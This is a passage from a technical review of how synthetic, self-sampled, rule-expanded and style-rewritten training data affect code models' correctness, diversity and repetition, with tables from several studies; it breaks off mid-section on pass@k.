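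The rise in other errors is too large to be chance, so the generated code did get worse. But this broad category could include both programs with faulty logic and programs that the software cut off at a length limit, perhaps because the model kept repeating itself. Song and colleagues include no sample programs that would settle this. They also don't measure diversity, so the experiment shows a loss of correctness but not whether the output became less varied.

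### The missing comparison with human code

Song and colleagues did not train any of the models on human-written code for the same number of steps, so there is no way to tell how much of the decline comes from the self-generated data and how much from the fine-tuning itself.

Over-training is one possible explanation. If each training step processes a batch of 16 samples, 3,000 steps would take the model through a set of 5,000 samples almost ten times. In the trivia experiment by Sumit and colleagues, skipping the second pass over the answers preserved more of the model's variety than any other single change.

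The training losses would fit this account. SantaCoder's first-round loss was 0.06 per token, a perplexity of 1.06, so hardly any token in the training set was unexpected to the model. The first-round loss was 0.20 for StarCoder2, 0.11 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.04 for Code Llama, and all four models had lower losses by the fifth round. A loss this low can mean that the model has memorised its training set, or that the programs were highly predictable to begin with, which would itself be a sign of low diversity. Measuring the loss on fresh programs from the same generator would distinguish these explanations, because a model that had memorised its training set would do much worse on the fresh programs.

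The models may also have become less likely to answer in the form the tests require. A benchmark usually calls a function by name and checks what it returns. If a model gives the function another name, or writes a script that prints the result, it fails every test even if its method is right. The import errors suggest that many of the training programs looked more like files from a software project than like short answers to exercises. This would lower scores more on MBPP+ than on HumanEval+, which supplies the function's first line, and the models did lose more points on MBPP+. The evidence is circumstantial, but reading a few dozen of the failed answers would be a quick way to check this explanation.

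A control experiment would train the model on 5,000 human-written programs, with the same prompts, format and number of steps. If scores still fell by a third or more in the first round, the cause would be the training recipe; if they held steady, it would be the self-generated data. In the closest existing result, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned CodeLlama-Python on existing functions, which left its HumanEval+ score unchanged but lowered its average in other programming languages. Fine-tuning on human code therefore doesn't necessarily halve a model's score, but it can still reduce performance. Their recipe was too different from that of Song and colleagues to serve as a control.

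This gap matters less for the paper's main purpose, which is to compare filters. Every version of the loop trains for the same number of steps, so over-training alone would not favour one filter over another.

### Ten generations of rising perplexity

The other experiment comes from *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of research methods in computer security by Evertz, Risse and colleagues. They reviewed 72 papers that used language models and found that ten involved training on model-generated data. None of the ten discussed the risk of model collapse. To demonstrate that risk, Evertz and colleagues adapted the OPT-125m experiment of Shumailov and colleagues to code.

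The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The model was first fine-tuned on 50,000 Python samples. It then continued 128-token sequences from the data for up to 2,048 tokens each, producing 50,000 new samples for the next model. This process was repeated for ten generations, with five passes over the data in each. Each later model trained only on the output of the one before.

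Evertz and colleagues used the first fine-tuned model to measure the perplexity of each generation's programs. The average and the spread both rose from generation to generation, meaning that the programs became harder for that model to predict, some much more so than others.

This measure shows drift from the starting point, but not whether the output became narrower. The table illustrates this with the example model from the previous section, which has probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 for methods A to D. It gives the perplexity that this model would assign to the output of four possible successors.

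| What the later model writes | Perplexity under the original model |
|---|---|
| The original mix of methods | 2.8 |
| Only method A | 1.7 |
| All four methods equally often | 6.0 |
| Only method D | 20 |

If the successor uses only A, it has no variety and its perplexity falls. If it uses all four methods equally often, it is more varied and its perplexity rises. If it uses only D, it has no variety and its perplexity is the highest of all. The rise that Evertz and colleagues observed is therefore compatible with either more diversity or less. The rise is evidence against the model simply settling on its own most likely programs, because that would have lowered the average perplexity.

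Perplexity does not measure correctness either. Evertz and colleagues describe their result as a decline in performance and warn that such models could introduce subtle bugs, but they did not run the generated programs or give the models programming problems to solve, so their experiment does not test this warning. The warning may well be right, and the results of Song and colleagues make it more plausible.

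Evertz and colleagues call the original samples real data, but the dataset's name, *self-oss-instruct-sc2-exec-filter-50k*, indicates that a model wrote them and a filter kept the ones that ran. "Self-oss-instruct" suggests a version of the OSS-Instruct recipe in which a model writes its own training examples, and "sc2" presumably stands for StarCoder2. If so, the loop began with filtered, model-generated code rather than human code, and the first generation may have lost the benefit of that filter. The scoring model had also made five training passes over the original samples before it scored them, so its perplexity on them is artificially low, which exaggerates the first step of the increase. Perplexity also rises in the later steps, which don't have this problem.

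### How far the results carry over

Each of the results from Song and colleagues appears to come from a single run. They include a table of additional runs to check robustness, but it is labelled "single-seed", and its fifth-round scores for the unfiltered models are identical to the main ones. Evertz and colleagues also report one random seed.

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, shows that runs of the same set-up can differ enough for a single run to mislead. Lin used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming. The models wrote programs, and training made the ones that passed tests more likely. Over ten successive campaigns of 20 steps each, pass@1 climbed quickly and then fell back, sometimes almost to zero. In one set-up meant to prevent this, two of three runs beat the standard method, but the third collapsed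 in the last campaign and pulled the average down to 17.0%, with an interval from 0 to 28.1%.

Learning to imitate broken code is unlikely to explain the fall in Lin's results, because only programs that passed the tests earned a reward. Lin attributes the fall to over-optimisation on a fixed set of tasks, and penalties for moving too far from the earlier model did not prevent it. Lin used reinforcement learning, whereas Song and colleagues used fine-tuning, but Lin's results show that a training loop can ruin a code model without any bad examples to copy.

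The results also depend on what carries over from one round to the next. Song and colleagues count their training steps cumulatively, 15,000 over five rounds, which implies that each round continued from the previous round's weights. Damage could then accumulate in the model even if the data stayed the same. *Break Step*, the study of text models that looked at repeated random seeds, avoids this by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model in every generation, so only the text carries over. Using the same design on code, with a few thousand programs per round, would show how much of the decline comes from the data.

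Both code experiments replaced the whole training set in every round, which is more plausible for fine-tuning than for the web-scale training that Schaeffer and colleagues had in mind. But few developers would keep training on programs they had never run. The main models in both studies are also small and at least two years old. A stronger model writes fewer broken programs, so it has fewer of its own mistakes to learn from, but neither study shows whether this would slow the decline. Song and colleagues mention extended unfiltered runs of the 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoder, but their full round-by-round tables cover only the four smaller models.

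Repeated self-training does not always make a model worse, even a small one. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) pruned Gemma-2B's generated answers before training the model on them. Over four rounds on a set of contest programming problems, pass@1 edged up from 0.9% to 1.14%, while pass@50 levelled off. On school mathematics problems, where the model started out much stronger, pass@1 rose from 41.9% to 57.6%, but pass@20 mostly stopped improving after the first round. The model became more likely to get a problem right on the first try without solving many more problems overall. This is closer to what narrowing alone would produce, and it is visible only because the study reports pass@k for large k as well as pass@1.

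## Does expanding code by fixed rules, or rewriting it in one style, have the same effect?

A fixed rule that preserves meaning turns a working program into another working program, so it doesn't add the model's own bugs to the training set the way self-sampled data can. But rules can still change how common each kind of program is, and a model fine-tuned on the result learns the new frequencies.

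### How rule-based expansion works

The script first parses a program into a syntax tree, a structured outline of its statements. It then looks for places where a rule applies and writes out a changed version. Take this function, which collects the even numbers in a list and counts them:

```python
def evens(nums):
    out = []
    count = 0
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        if nums[i] % 2 == 0:
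            out.append(nums[i])
            count += 1
    return out, count
```

One rule renames variables, another reorders independent statements, and a third turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Together they produce this:

```python
def evens(values):
    n = 0
    kept = []
    j = 0
    while j < len(values):
        if values[j] % 2 == 0:
            kept.append(values[j])
            n += 1
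        j += 1
    return kept, n
```

Both versions use the same method. Each rule has conditions. For example, the script can swap two statements only if neither depends on the other. Rewriting a loop as a `while` loop needs extra care if it contains `continue`, which jumps straight to the next pass, because the jump could skip `j += 1` and the loop would never end.

A template is a prewritten problem and solution with blanks. A script fills the blanks with random values, so the task might be to find the numbers divisible by 3 in one example and by 7 in the next.

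Fixed rules can change some programs in more ways than others. *ComPass* (2026), a study of how to judge automatic bug fixes, used rules from SPAT, a published collection for Java. The rules turned 485,106 code snippets into 1,234,020 variants (about 2.5 per snippet) and 2,274 bug fixes into 10,983 variants (about 4.8 per fix).

Expanding code by fixed rules can make common patterns even more common if more rules apply to them. Suppose that 60 of 100 functions loop over a list and five rules apply to each, while only one rule applies to each of the other 40. If a script keeps every original and adds one new version per rule, the 60 functions become 360 and the 40 become 80, so the first group's share rises from 60% to about 82%.

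| Group | Functions | Versions of each | Examples after expansion | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops over a list | 60 | 6 | 360 | 60% | 82% |
| Everything else | 40 | 2 | 80 | 40% | 18% |

The training set is now more than four times as large but contains no new solution methods. If the script also stored every combination of rules, each function in the first group would have 32 versions and each in the second would have two, and the first group's share of the training set would rise to 96%.

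Expansion can also reduce the share of common code. If five rules applied to each of the 40 rarer functions and one rule to each of the 60 common ones, the common group's share would fall to 33%. Common code probably gains share more often, because people write rules for common constructs such as loops and conditions, while a one-line formula has little to change beyond its variable names. A developer can keep the shares at 60% and 40% by sampling one version of each function for every pass over the data.

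Fixed rules add variety in the features they alter. If 90 loops in a dataset use `for` and 10 use `while`, and a script adds the opposite version of each, the dataset then has 100 of each. The same expansion can make wording more varied while narrowing the mix of methods, and a diversity score based on n-grams could still rise.

### Expansion barely changes correctness

Kuang, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared rule-based expansion with other ways of improving a fine-tuning set in *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation*. They adapted 12 of SPAT's 17 rules to Python, applied them to existing solutions and discarded any new version that failed a test. They then fine-tuned the 1B and 3B versions of Llama-3.2 and the 1.5B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder.

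The problems came from MBPP (374 training problems) and two collections of contest problems, APPS (4,337) and CodeContests (7,278). Each model was trained on one collection at a time, then tested on unseen problems from the same collection. The table gives pass@1 in per cent, averaged over the four models.

| Training set | APPS | CodeContests | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 8.80 | 6.36 | 38.95 |
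| Originals expanded by rules | 9.15 | 6.97 | 39.05 |
| Originals tidied by formatting tools | 10.00 | 6.97 | 41.95 |
| The 20% of originals most consistent in style | 9.45 | 9.02 | 41.45 |
| Solutions from a stronger teacher | 14.15 | 11.07 | 43.70 |
| Teacher solutions expanded by rules | 13.30 | 10.66 | 42.55 |

The gains from expansion are tiny. Of the four models' 4,488 attempts across the three benchmarks, 998 were correct with expansion, compared with 986 without it. Of the twelve pairings of model and benchmark, seven improved, four got worse and one stayed the same. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, fell from 37.8% to 36.4% on MBPP. The average share of tests passed per problem, which gives credit for partly correct programs, rose on APPS but fell on the other two benchmarks. Kuang and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so chance could explain all of these differences.

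The teacher, Gemini-2.0-flash, had up to five attempts at each training problem, and the original solution stayed if none passed the tests. Training on the teacher's solutions helped far more than expanding the original code by fixed rules, and applying those rules to the teacher's solutions lowered all three averages slightly.

Kuang and colleagues suggest that the rules had little effect because they barely changed the data. They measured the distance between the embeddings of the original and altered training sets. On APPS, this distance was 0.70 for expansion and 2.51 for the teacher's version. But the teacher's version also contained knowledge that the original solutions may have lacked, so the size of the change may not explain its effect. On CodeContests, the formatting tools changed the data less than expansion did (0.43 against 1.09), but average pass@1 was the same.

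Expansion did affect the models' style. Models trained on expanded data wrote programs averaging 23 lines, compared with 19 for models trained on tidied, cleaned or selected data. The study doesn't show whether their programs became more or less varied, because it counts only one answer per problem.

### Rules that vary the order of writing

Repeated sampling is a better test of variety, and one set of rules, LintSeq, did very well on it. LintSeq, introduced in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2024), leaves the finished program unchanged and varies the order in which the model learns to write it.

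LintSeq works backwards. It deletes a random line from a program, then runs a linter, a tool that detects errors without running the code. If the deletion has broken other lines, it deletes those too. It repeats these steps until nothing is left, then reverses the sequence, so that each deletion becomes an insertion. Consider a function that adds up a list:

```python
def total(xs):
    s = 0
    for x in xs:
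        s += x
    return s
```

LintSeq might delete `return s` first. If it then deletes `s += x`, the loop has no body, so it deletes the `for` line too. Finally, it deletes `s = 0`, which leaves the function empty, so it also deletes the first line. The reversed sequence has three edits: start the function and set `s` to zero, add the loop, and add the return statement. Other random choices would give a different order.

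Piterbarg and colleagues applied this to about 88,900 pairs of instructions and Python programs, producing five edit sequences for each pair. Other language models had written the programs, so the rules expanded teacher-generated data. They fine-tuned each model once on whole programs and once on edit sequences. The table shows the HumanEval results in per cent.

| Model | pass@1, whole programs | pass@1, edits | pass@50, whole programs | pass@50, edits |
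|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2.6B) | 15.3 | 22.0 | 41.7 | 55.5 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 35.2 | 38.4 | 62.2 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 38.4 | 38.5 | 64.2 | 82.7 |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 50.2 | 49.7 | 81.4 | 89.6 |

Llama 3.1 is the clearest case. With edit training, its pass@1 on CodeContests hardly moved, from 2.7% to 2.9%, while its pass@100 rose from 12.8% to 21.8%. The model wrote about as many correct programs as before, but they solved many more of the problems. Narrowing would produce the opposite pattern. Piterbarg and colleagues conclude that the programs became more diverse, though pass@k is indirect evidence and does not count different methods.

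The order of the edits affects the results. A 400-million-parameter model trained on edits made by deleting lines at random, without the linter, solved fewer problems than one trained with LintSeq. Its HumanEval pass@1 was 6.0% instead of 8.4%, and its pass@50 was 20.8% instead of 27.2%. Both versions had the same number of training examples, so the difference comes from using the linter to choose the edits.

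The comparison with whole programs is harder to interpret. Both models trained for the same number of steps, but the edit set had five sequences for every program. If the batches were the same size, the whole-program model trained on each of its examples about five times as often. Repetition can narrow a model's output, as Sumit and colleagues found with trivia answers, so it may explain part of the gap at pass@50. Training on five rule-made variants of each whole program would help separate the effect of repetition from that of the edit sequences.

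A follow-up paper, *D3* (Piterbarg et al., 2025), used edit sequences in an extra stage of training before fine-tuning. This improved pass@1 by 3 to 6 points on code writing and repair tasks for Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The dataset contains 8 billion tokens built from 850,000 human-written Python files, so it doesn't depend on model-written programs. However, a language model added an explanation to each example, so the gain doesn't come from rules alone.

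Edit training did much worse than whole-file training in another setting. Andrejev (2026), in *Diffs vs. Whole Files*, trained two small models to change existing files written in Dart, a language for building apps. One version of each model wrote out the whole new file, while the other made a series of search-and-replace edits. With Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, 90% of the whole files passed an automatic check for errors, compared with 50% of the edited ones, even though the edit version had about ten times as much training data.

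Much of the damage came from how the software applied the edits. If the text to be replaced occurred more than once, the software changed the first occurrence, which was often the wrong one. Among completed attempts in which the text was repeated, 17.5% passed, compared with 80% of the rest. But whole-file output passed 92% of the time on nearly the same easier tasks, so repeated text explains only part of the gap.

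These results don't contradict LintSeq's gains in variety. Andrejev took one answer per task at temperature 0, which cannot show the benefit of repeated sampling, and checked for errors without running tests. LintSeq also builds a new program only by inserting code, so it never involves finding and replacing text in a working file.

### Templates against model-written examples

The closest comparison of template-made and model-made fine-tuning data comes from chip design. In *CraftRTL*, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned StarCoder2-15B to write Verilog, a language that describes circuits. They first had a large language model write 80,100 examples, including 15,000 meant to teach problems stated as truth tables, state diagrams or signal charts. After fine-tuning, StarCoder2-15B solved only 22% of such problems in a benchmark, up from 10%. The model that wrote the examples was itself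 poor at these formats, which made its answers hard to check.

Liu, Tsai and colleagues then wrote scripts that produced 28,500 examples of the same kinds. One script picks a random truth table and derives a matching formula and circuit from it, so the answer is correct by construction. Adding these examples raised pass@1 from 54.7% to 62.0% on VerilogEval-Human, the part of the benchmark that includes such problems. On VerilogEval-Machine, whose descriptions come from a language model, pass@1 fell slightly, from 75.2% to 73.9%.

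For a table with four inputs, the script can choose among 3^16, or about 43 million, combinations, so the problems vary widely, but every formula has the same standard form. This suits a task where the model lacks a skill and one reliable method is enough, but it would be a poor way to teach several methods.

The experiment doesn't show whether templates beat models in general. The template examples were added to the model-written ones, which increased the total amount of data, and they targeted a known weakness. On ordinary Python problems, by contrast, Kuang and colleagues found that teacher solutions clearly beat rules. In both studies, the better source supplied correct answers to problems that the model being trained had trouble with.

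### Rewriting code in one style

Expansion adds versions of a program, whereas restyling replaces the original with a single preferred version. Kuang and colleagues restyled code lightly, using formatting tools to standardise layout, quotation marks and comments and to remove unused code. Average pass@1 rose or held steady on every benchmark. Keeping only the solutions most consistent in style also raised the averages, even though it discarded four-fifths of the data.

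Two larger experiments had a language model rewrite the code, which allowed much deeper changes than fixed rules. Both then used the rewritten code for continued pretraining, in which a model trains on billions of tokens of code and text, rather than for fine-tuning on prompts and answers. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (Fujii, Tajima and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to rewrite Python files to follow Google's style guide. Compared with training on the original files, training Llama-3.1-8B on the rewritten files raised its HumanEval score by 7 to 9 points but lowered its MBPP score by about 10.

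Fujii and colleagues traced the fall in MBPP scores to function names. Many MBPP tests call functions by names that break the style guide, so a model that has learned to write names that follow the guide fails these tests with an "undefined" error. They considered the benchmark misleading and excluded it from their evaluation.

Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026), in *CodeAlchemy*, found a far larger drop. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, rewrite code in 15 languages to follow official style guides and include tests, documentation and error handling. They then continued pretraining a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of different mixtures. The table gives pass@1 in per cent.

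| Training data | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 28.7 | 58.7 |
| Rewritten code | 40.9 | 5.6 |
| Half raw, half rewritten | 30.5 | 60.3 |
| Rewritten code and short exercises | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Several kinds of generated data, no raw code | 40.2 | 38.6 |
| The same kinds with 10% raw code | 39.6 | 45.2 |
| The same kinds with 20% raw code | 40.2 | 52.9 |

The generated data included rewritten files, exercises, developers' requests, conversations and records of programs running. With 20% raw code added, the model kept all of its gain on HumanEval and recovered most of its MBPP score. With an even split of raw and rewritten code, it recovered its full MBPP score but lost nearly all of the HumanEval gain.

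Gupta and colleagues also blame function names for the harm on MBPP. MBPP requires names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, which the rewriting changes to lower case. HumanEval supplies the function's first line, so the lower-case naming does no harm there. The model also got better at predicting what a given program does, which suggests that it had not lost its understanding of code.

Capitalization alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 58.7% to 5.6%. Many MBPP names, such as `similar_elements`, already follow the style guide, so a model that changed only capitals would still pass those problems. The model may have replaced whole names or added surrounding code that interfered with the tests. Correcting the names in the failed answers and rerunning the tests would show how much of the drop remains. Scores also fell in some other languages, from 26.1% to 7.1% in JavaScript and from 20.7% to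 3.7% in Java. The even split with raw code did not restore the Java score.

Even if naming is the whole cause, the model has still lost diversity. The raw code contained unconventional names, the rewriting removed them, and the model stopped producing them even when the task required them. This would also cause failures outside the benchmark, because software that calls `is_Power_Of_Two` won't work if the model gives the function a different name.

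After five passes over the rewritten code, totaling 600 billion tokens, the model scored 35.4% on HumanEval and 4.0% on MBPP, both lower than after 100 billion tokens. A model trained on about as many tokens, in one pass over the varied mixture without raw code, scored 46.3% and 43.9%. Fine-tuning that model on 5 million Python tasks raised its scores to 83.5% and 63.2%. A model pretrained on raw code and fine-tuned in the same way scored 76.8% and 57.4%. A uniform style in part of the pretraining data therefore did no lasting damage on these benchmarks.

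The choice of rewriting model also mattered. Gupta and colleagues had smaller models rewrite the Python files and trained on 10 billion tokens of each version. Training on files from Gemma-3-4B gave an MBPP score of 63.0%, compared with 5.6% for files from gpt-oss-20b. The HumanEval score was also slightly better with the Gemma files. They conclude that the weaker model preserved more of the original variety. Its rewritten files were also less than half as long on average, so it seems to have added much less code.

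## Does generated training data make code models repeat themselves?

Code models sometimes write the same line repeatedly until the software stops them. Generated training data could make this worse if it contains such loops. There is little direct evidence, and it is mixed. Some models repeat themselves far less after fine-tuning on generated code.

### Three meanings of repetition

Researchers use "repetition" for three different problems. A program can loop on the same tokens, with `x = x + 1` on line after line. It can also repeat a structure with small changes, as in this part of a longer chain of conditions:

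```python
elif k == 1: return a
elif k == 2: return b
elif k == 3: return c
```

A model can also repeat itself by answering many prompts with one template, such as an empty list followed by a `for` loop. Each program may contain no repetition, so this problem shows up only when someone compares answers. The next section covers those comparisons.

*Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "content repetition", in which tokens loop, from "structural repetition", in which a pattern recurs. Structural repetition was much more common in the output examined, which came from models such as CodeLlama and ChatGPT. *Code Copycat Conundrum* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts repetitive programs into 20 patterns, ranging from a number that fills a line with nines to a function that the model defines repeatedly.

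The repetition rate is 1 minus the share of n-grams that are distinct, so it is high when the same sequence of tokens keeps recurring. For example, if the five-token line `x = x + 1` appears three times in a row, the 15 tokens contain 12 four-grams, ignoring line breaks. Only 5 are distinct, because the sequence repeats every five tokens, so the rate is 1 − 5/12, or about 0.58.

The three `elif` lines contain 18 four-grams, all different, so their repetition rate is 0. Dong and colleagues detect this kind of repetition by replacing the code with the grammar rules behind it. Each line becomes four symbols: `elif`, a condition, a colon and a block of code. The resulting 12 symbols contain nine four-grams, only four of them distinct, so the rate rises to 0.56.

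### Comparing models with human code

Ordinary code repeats more than prose because a programmer has to use the same name each time they refer to a variable, while an essayist can use a synonym or a pronoun. Programs also reuse a small set of keywords, brackets and stock phrases such as `for i in range(`. The repetition rate of generated code is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for human code that does the same job.

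Liu and colleagues measured baseline repetition in 19 code models from 2023 and 2024. They gave the models HumanEval and MBPP problems, removed most punctuation from the answers and counted repeated three-word sequences. The repetition rate was 3.3% in the benchmarks' own solutions and ranged from 4.4% to 47.2% across the models. Exact repeats made up 0.5% of the lines in the benchmark solutions and 35.7% of the lines from CodeLlama-13B, the most repetitive model.

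These figures probably exaggerate how much the models repeat themselves in normal use. Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding, which makes loops hard to escape. The benchmark solutions are also short and stop when the task is done, whereas a model could keep writing for up to 512 tokens. Longer text is more likely to repeat a sequence.

### How a loop keeps itself going

Continuing a pattern already in the text is often a good prediction. Dong and colleagues tracked token probabilities as CodeLlama wrote a long `elif` chain at temperature 0. The branches had different conditions and contents, but the probability of another `elif` rose as the chain grew, and so did the average probability of the tokens in each branch. Longer chains are rarer in human code, so the probability of another branch ought to fall.

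Small changes in that confidence greatly affect the probability of a long chain. If the chance of another branch is 0.9 each time, the chance of 20 more in a row is 12%. At 0.99, it is 82%. Under greedy decoding, the chain continues as long as another branch is the most likely option, even if its probability is far below 0.9.

Looped programs could strengthen this habit if they end up in a training set. Suppose 95 of 100 self-sampled programs are 100 tokens long and the other five loop until the software cuts them off at 1,024 tokens. Those five programs contain 35% of all the tokens, and the fine-tuning loss counts every token. The model already predicts most of the looped tokens with confidence, so each one adds little to the loss. But the cut-off programs also lack the marker that normally ends an answer, so they give the model a long pattern to imitate without an example of stopping.

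Self-training might also encourage loops even when the training set contains none. Loops are harder to escape at low temperatures, and Zhang and colleagues found that training on low-temperature samples has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. Together, these findings suggest that a model trained on its own low-temperature samples would loop more often, though neither study measured this.

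Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on ordinary text that links repetitive output to repetitive training data. A remedy based on that work, Repetition Dropout, reduces the model's attention to repeated words during training. When Dong and colleagues tried it on code, it did little to reduce structural repetition. They write that the cause of structural repetition remains unclear.

### How repetition breaks programs

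The most obvious damage is output that never ends. Liu and colleagues found 10,399 repetitive programs in a preliminary analysis, and 9,346 (about 90%) had run past the token limit. The software then cuts the program off, often mid-statement. Python can't run a file that it can't parse, so a broken last line can make a correct function above it fail every test.

Liu and colleagues wrote DeRep, a tool that finds consecutive repeats and deletes all but the first copy. On answers from the instruct version of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, it raised pass@1 from 18.5% to 40.4%. Deleting repeated text rarely corrects a faulty method, so the model had probably written a working solution to more than a fifth of the problems and then broken it by adding repeated text. This is good evidence that repetition can cause failures, but many of them are easy to avoid by discarding everything after the first complete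 function, as test scripts often do.

Dong and colleagues built a harder test, CodeRepetEval, from 2,048 prompts that tend to make models repeat themselves. A quarter of the prompts are correct programs with their last pattern repeated 5 to 10 more times. Another quarter come from repetitive answers to HumanEval and MBPP. The other half are partial files, taken from real projects, that had already triggered repetition in models.

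Their remedy, RPG (Repetition Penalization based on Grammar), changes how the software picks tokens without changing the model. While the model writes, a parser translates the code into grammar rules and a search looks for back-to-back repeats. For each repeat so far, RPG multiplies the scores of the tokens that would continue the pattern by 0.9. If another `elif` scored 0.8 before the penalty every time and the best alternative scored 0.2, the alternative would score higher after 14 repeats.

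The table shows results for CodeLlama-7B on the prompts from HumanEval and MBPP answers. The repetition rate is the one for grammar rules.

| Method | Programs that ended by themselves | Repetition rate | Programs that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 0.60 | 45.5% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 3.0% | 0.60 | 41.3% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 57.8% | 0.42 | 43.3% |
| Repetition Dropout | 0% | 0.57 | 21.8% |
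| Ordinary repetition penalty | 72.1% | 0.37 | 41.3% |
| RPG | 91.2% | 0.35 | 80.5% |

Raising the temperature or adding an ordinary repetition penalty made most programs end, but no more of them compiled than under greedy decoding. The penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, including names and brackets that programs must reuse, and programs often stopped in the wrong place. On the full HumanEval benchmark, the penalty cut pass@1 from 30.1% to 9.2%, so a low repetition rate does not indicate good code.

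RPG raised the HumanEval score from 30.1% to 32.5%, or about four more problems out of 164, and the MBPP score from 39.6% to 42.1%. CodeRepetEval consists of prompts that cause repetition, so RPG's large improvements there are weak evidence of how much it helps in everyday use. On ordinary benchmark problems, the loops that RPG can fix account for only a small share of CodeLlama's failures.

### Repetition before and after fine-tuning

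The models Liu and colleagues tested include nine pairs, each made up of an original model and its fine-tuned version. The table gives the percentage of repeated three-word sequences in these models' Python answers.

| Original model | Before | Fine-tuned version | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder (15.5B) | 15.0 | WizardCoder | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder (6.7B) | 12.0 | Magicoder | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder (6.7B) | 12.0 | DeepSeek-Coder Instruct | 29.8 |
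| DeepSeek-Coder (1.3B) | 14.4 | DeepSeek-Coder Instruct | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder (33B) | 11.5 | DeepSeek-Coder Instruct | 35.5 |
| StarCoder2 (15B) | 41.4 | StarCoder2 Instruct | 44.2 |
| CodeLlama (7B) | 40.7 | CodeLlama Instruct | 34.7 |
| CodeLlama (13B) | 47.2 | CodeLlama Instruct | 23.8 |
| CodeLlama (34B) | 17.3 | CodeLlama Instruct | 20.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning generally reduces repetition, but by their own figures repetition rose in five of the nine pairs. The two least repetitive models, WizardCoder and Magicoder, both learned from teacher-generated code, so generated data does not always make a model repeat itself. Even with the same base model, the 6.7B DeepSeek-Coder, the repetition rate fell by more than half in one fine-tuned version and more than doubled in another.

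The reason for that difference is uncertain. Liu and colleagues don't describe the data used to train the instruct versions. They also gave every model the benchmark prompts without chat formatting, and a model trained on chat-formatted requests may not stop when it should without that format.

Comparing StarCoder2 with its instruct version is probably the closest thing here to a test of self-sampled data. The instruct version appears to have been trained on programs that StarCoder2 wrote and a filter checked, like those in the dataset that Evertz and colleagues used. Repeated sequences rose slightly, from 41.4% to 44.2%, while repeated lines fell from 29.1% to 22.8%. These mixed results from one pair of models can't show that self-sampled code increases repetition, and they don't test several rounds of training without a filter.

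Dong and colleagues compared Llama 2, a general model, with CodeLlama, a version of it trained further on code. On the prompts with pasted-on patterns, 79% of CodeLlama's statements repeated an earlier structure, compared with 53% of Llama 2's. The researchers suggest that training on code makes structural repetition more likely. The effect is not universal, though, since DeepSeek-Coder, another code model, repeated structures in only 45% of its statements on the same prompts.

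A more controlled comparison comes from code completion, where the model sees the code before and after a gap and has to fill it. A common failure is to echo the context by copying a neighbouring line instead of writing the missing one. In *SynthCoder*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on files from popular public repositories. They made the training examples by using fixed rules to choose which part of each file to hide, so the code the models learned to write came from existing projects, not from their own samples.

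Some rules hid a single unit of the program's syntax. Others imitated the way programmers work, for example by hiding the rest of a line or the block of code after a comment. A final stage of preference training used pairs of good and bad completions to make each model more likely to produce the good one. The table gives the percentage of 32,000 completions that wrongly began by copying the line after the gap.

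| Stage | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Seed-Coder-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.47 | 1.47 |
| Fine-tuned with syntax rules only | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| Fine-tuned with both kinds of rule | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| After preference training | 0.19 | 0.60 |

Accuracy also improved after fine-tuning with both kinds of rule. The share of completions that exactly matched the original code rose from 50.8% to 55.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder and from 48.3% to 52.8% for Seed-Coder. The drop in echoing was too small to explain all of the gain, and it may not explain any of it, because the same training also taught the models to fill gaps better.

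The fine-tuned models still sometimes got stuck repeating code. Yu and colleagues sampled from them at temperature 1 to collect bad completions for the preference stage, and about 12.5% of the candidates repeated the surrounding code until they reached the length limit. In one example, the model filled the gap correctly and then repeatedly copied the code that followed the gap. The echo measure misses such cases because it covers only the first line of each completion.

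About one in eight of those samples was a runaway loop. Yu and colleagues used bad completions as examples to avoid rather than as ordinary training examples, and added pairs designed to discourage echoing. After preference training, Qwen2.5-Coder's echo rate was 0.19% with the added pairs and 0.22% without them, while Seed-Coder's was 0.60% with them and 0.76% without. A model's own mistakes can therefore be useful training data if the model is trained to avoid them.

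Song and colleagues don't report repetition rates for the programs from each round of their five-round experiment, so it is unclear whether repetition builds up. In one version they rejected any program with a repetition rate above 0.3, and the models still lost accuracy, so heavily repetitive training examples can't be the whole cause of the decline. Counting repeated sequences in the unfiltered programs they ran from rounds 1 and 5 would show whether repetition explains part of the rise in "other" errors.

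## Does less varied output mean fewer correct programs?

Less variety between programs may not reduce the number that are correct, since a model could be writing the same correct function every time. Variety matters when the first attempt can fail and someone can test another. Repetition within a single program is a separate problem that usually breaks the program.

### Two models, ten problems

Suppose two models attempt the same ten problems. The even model has a 0.3 chance of solving each one on any attempt. The uneven model has a 0.8 chance on five of them and no chance on the other five. The table gives each model's pass@k.

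| Attempts (k) | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

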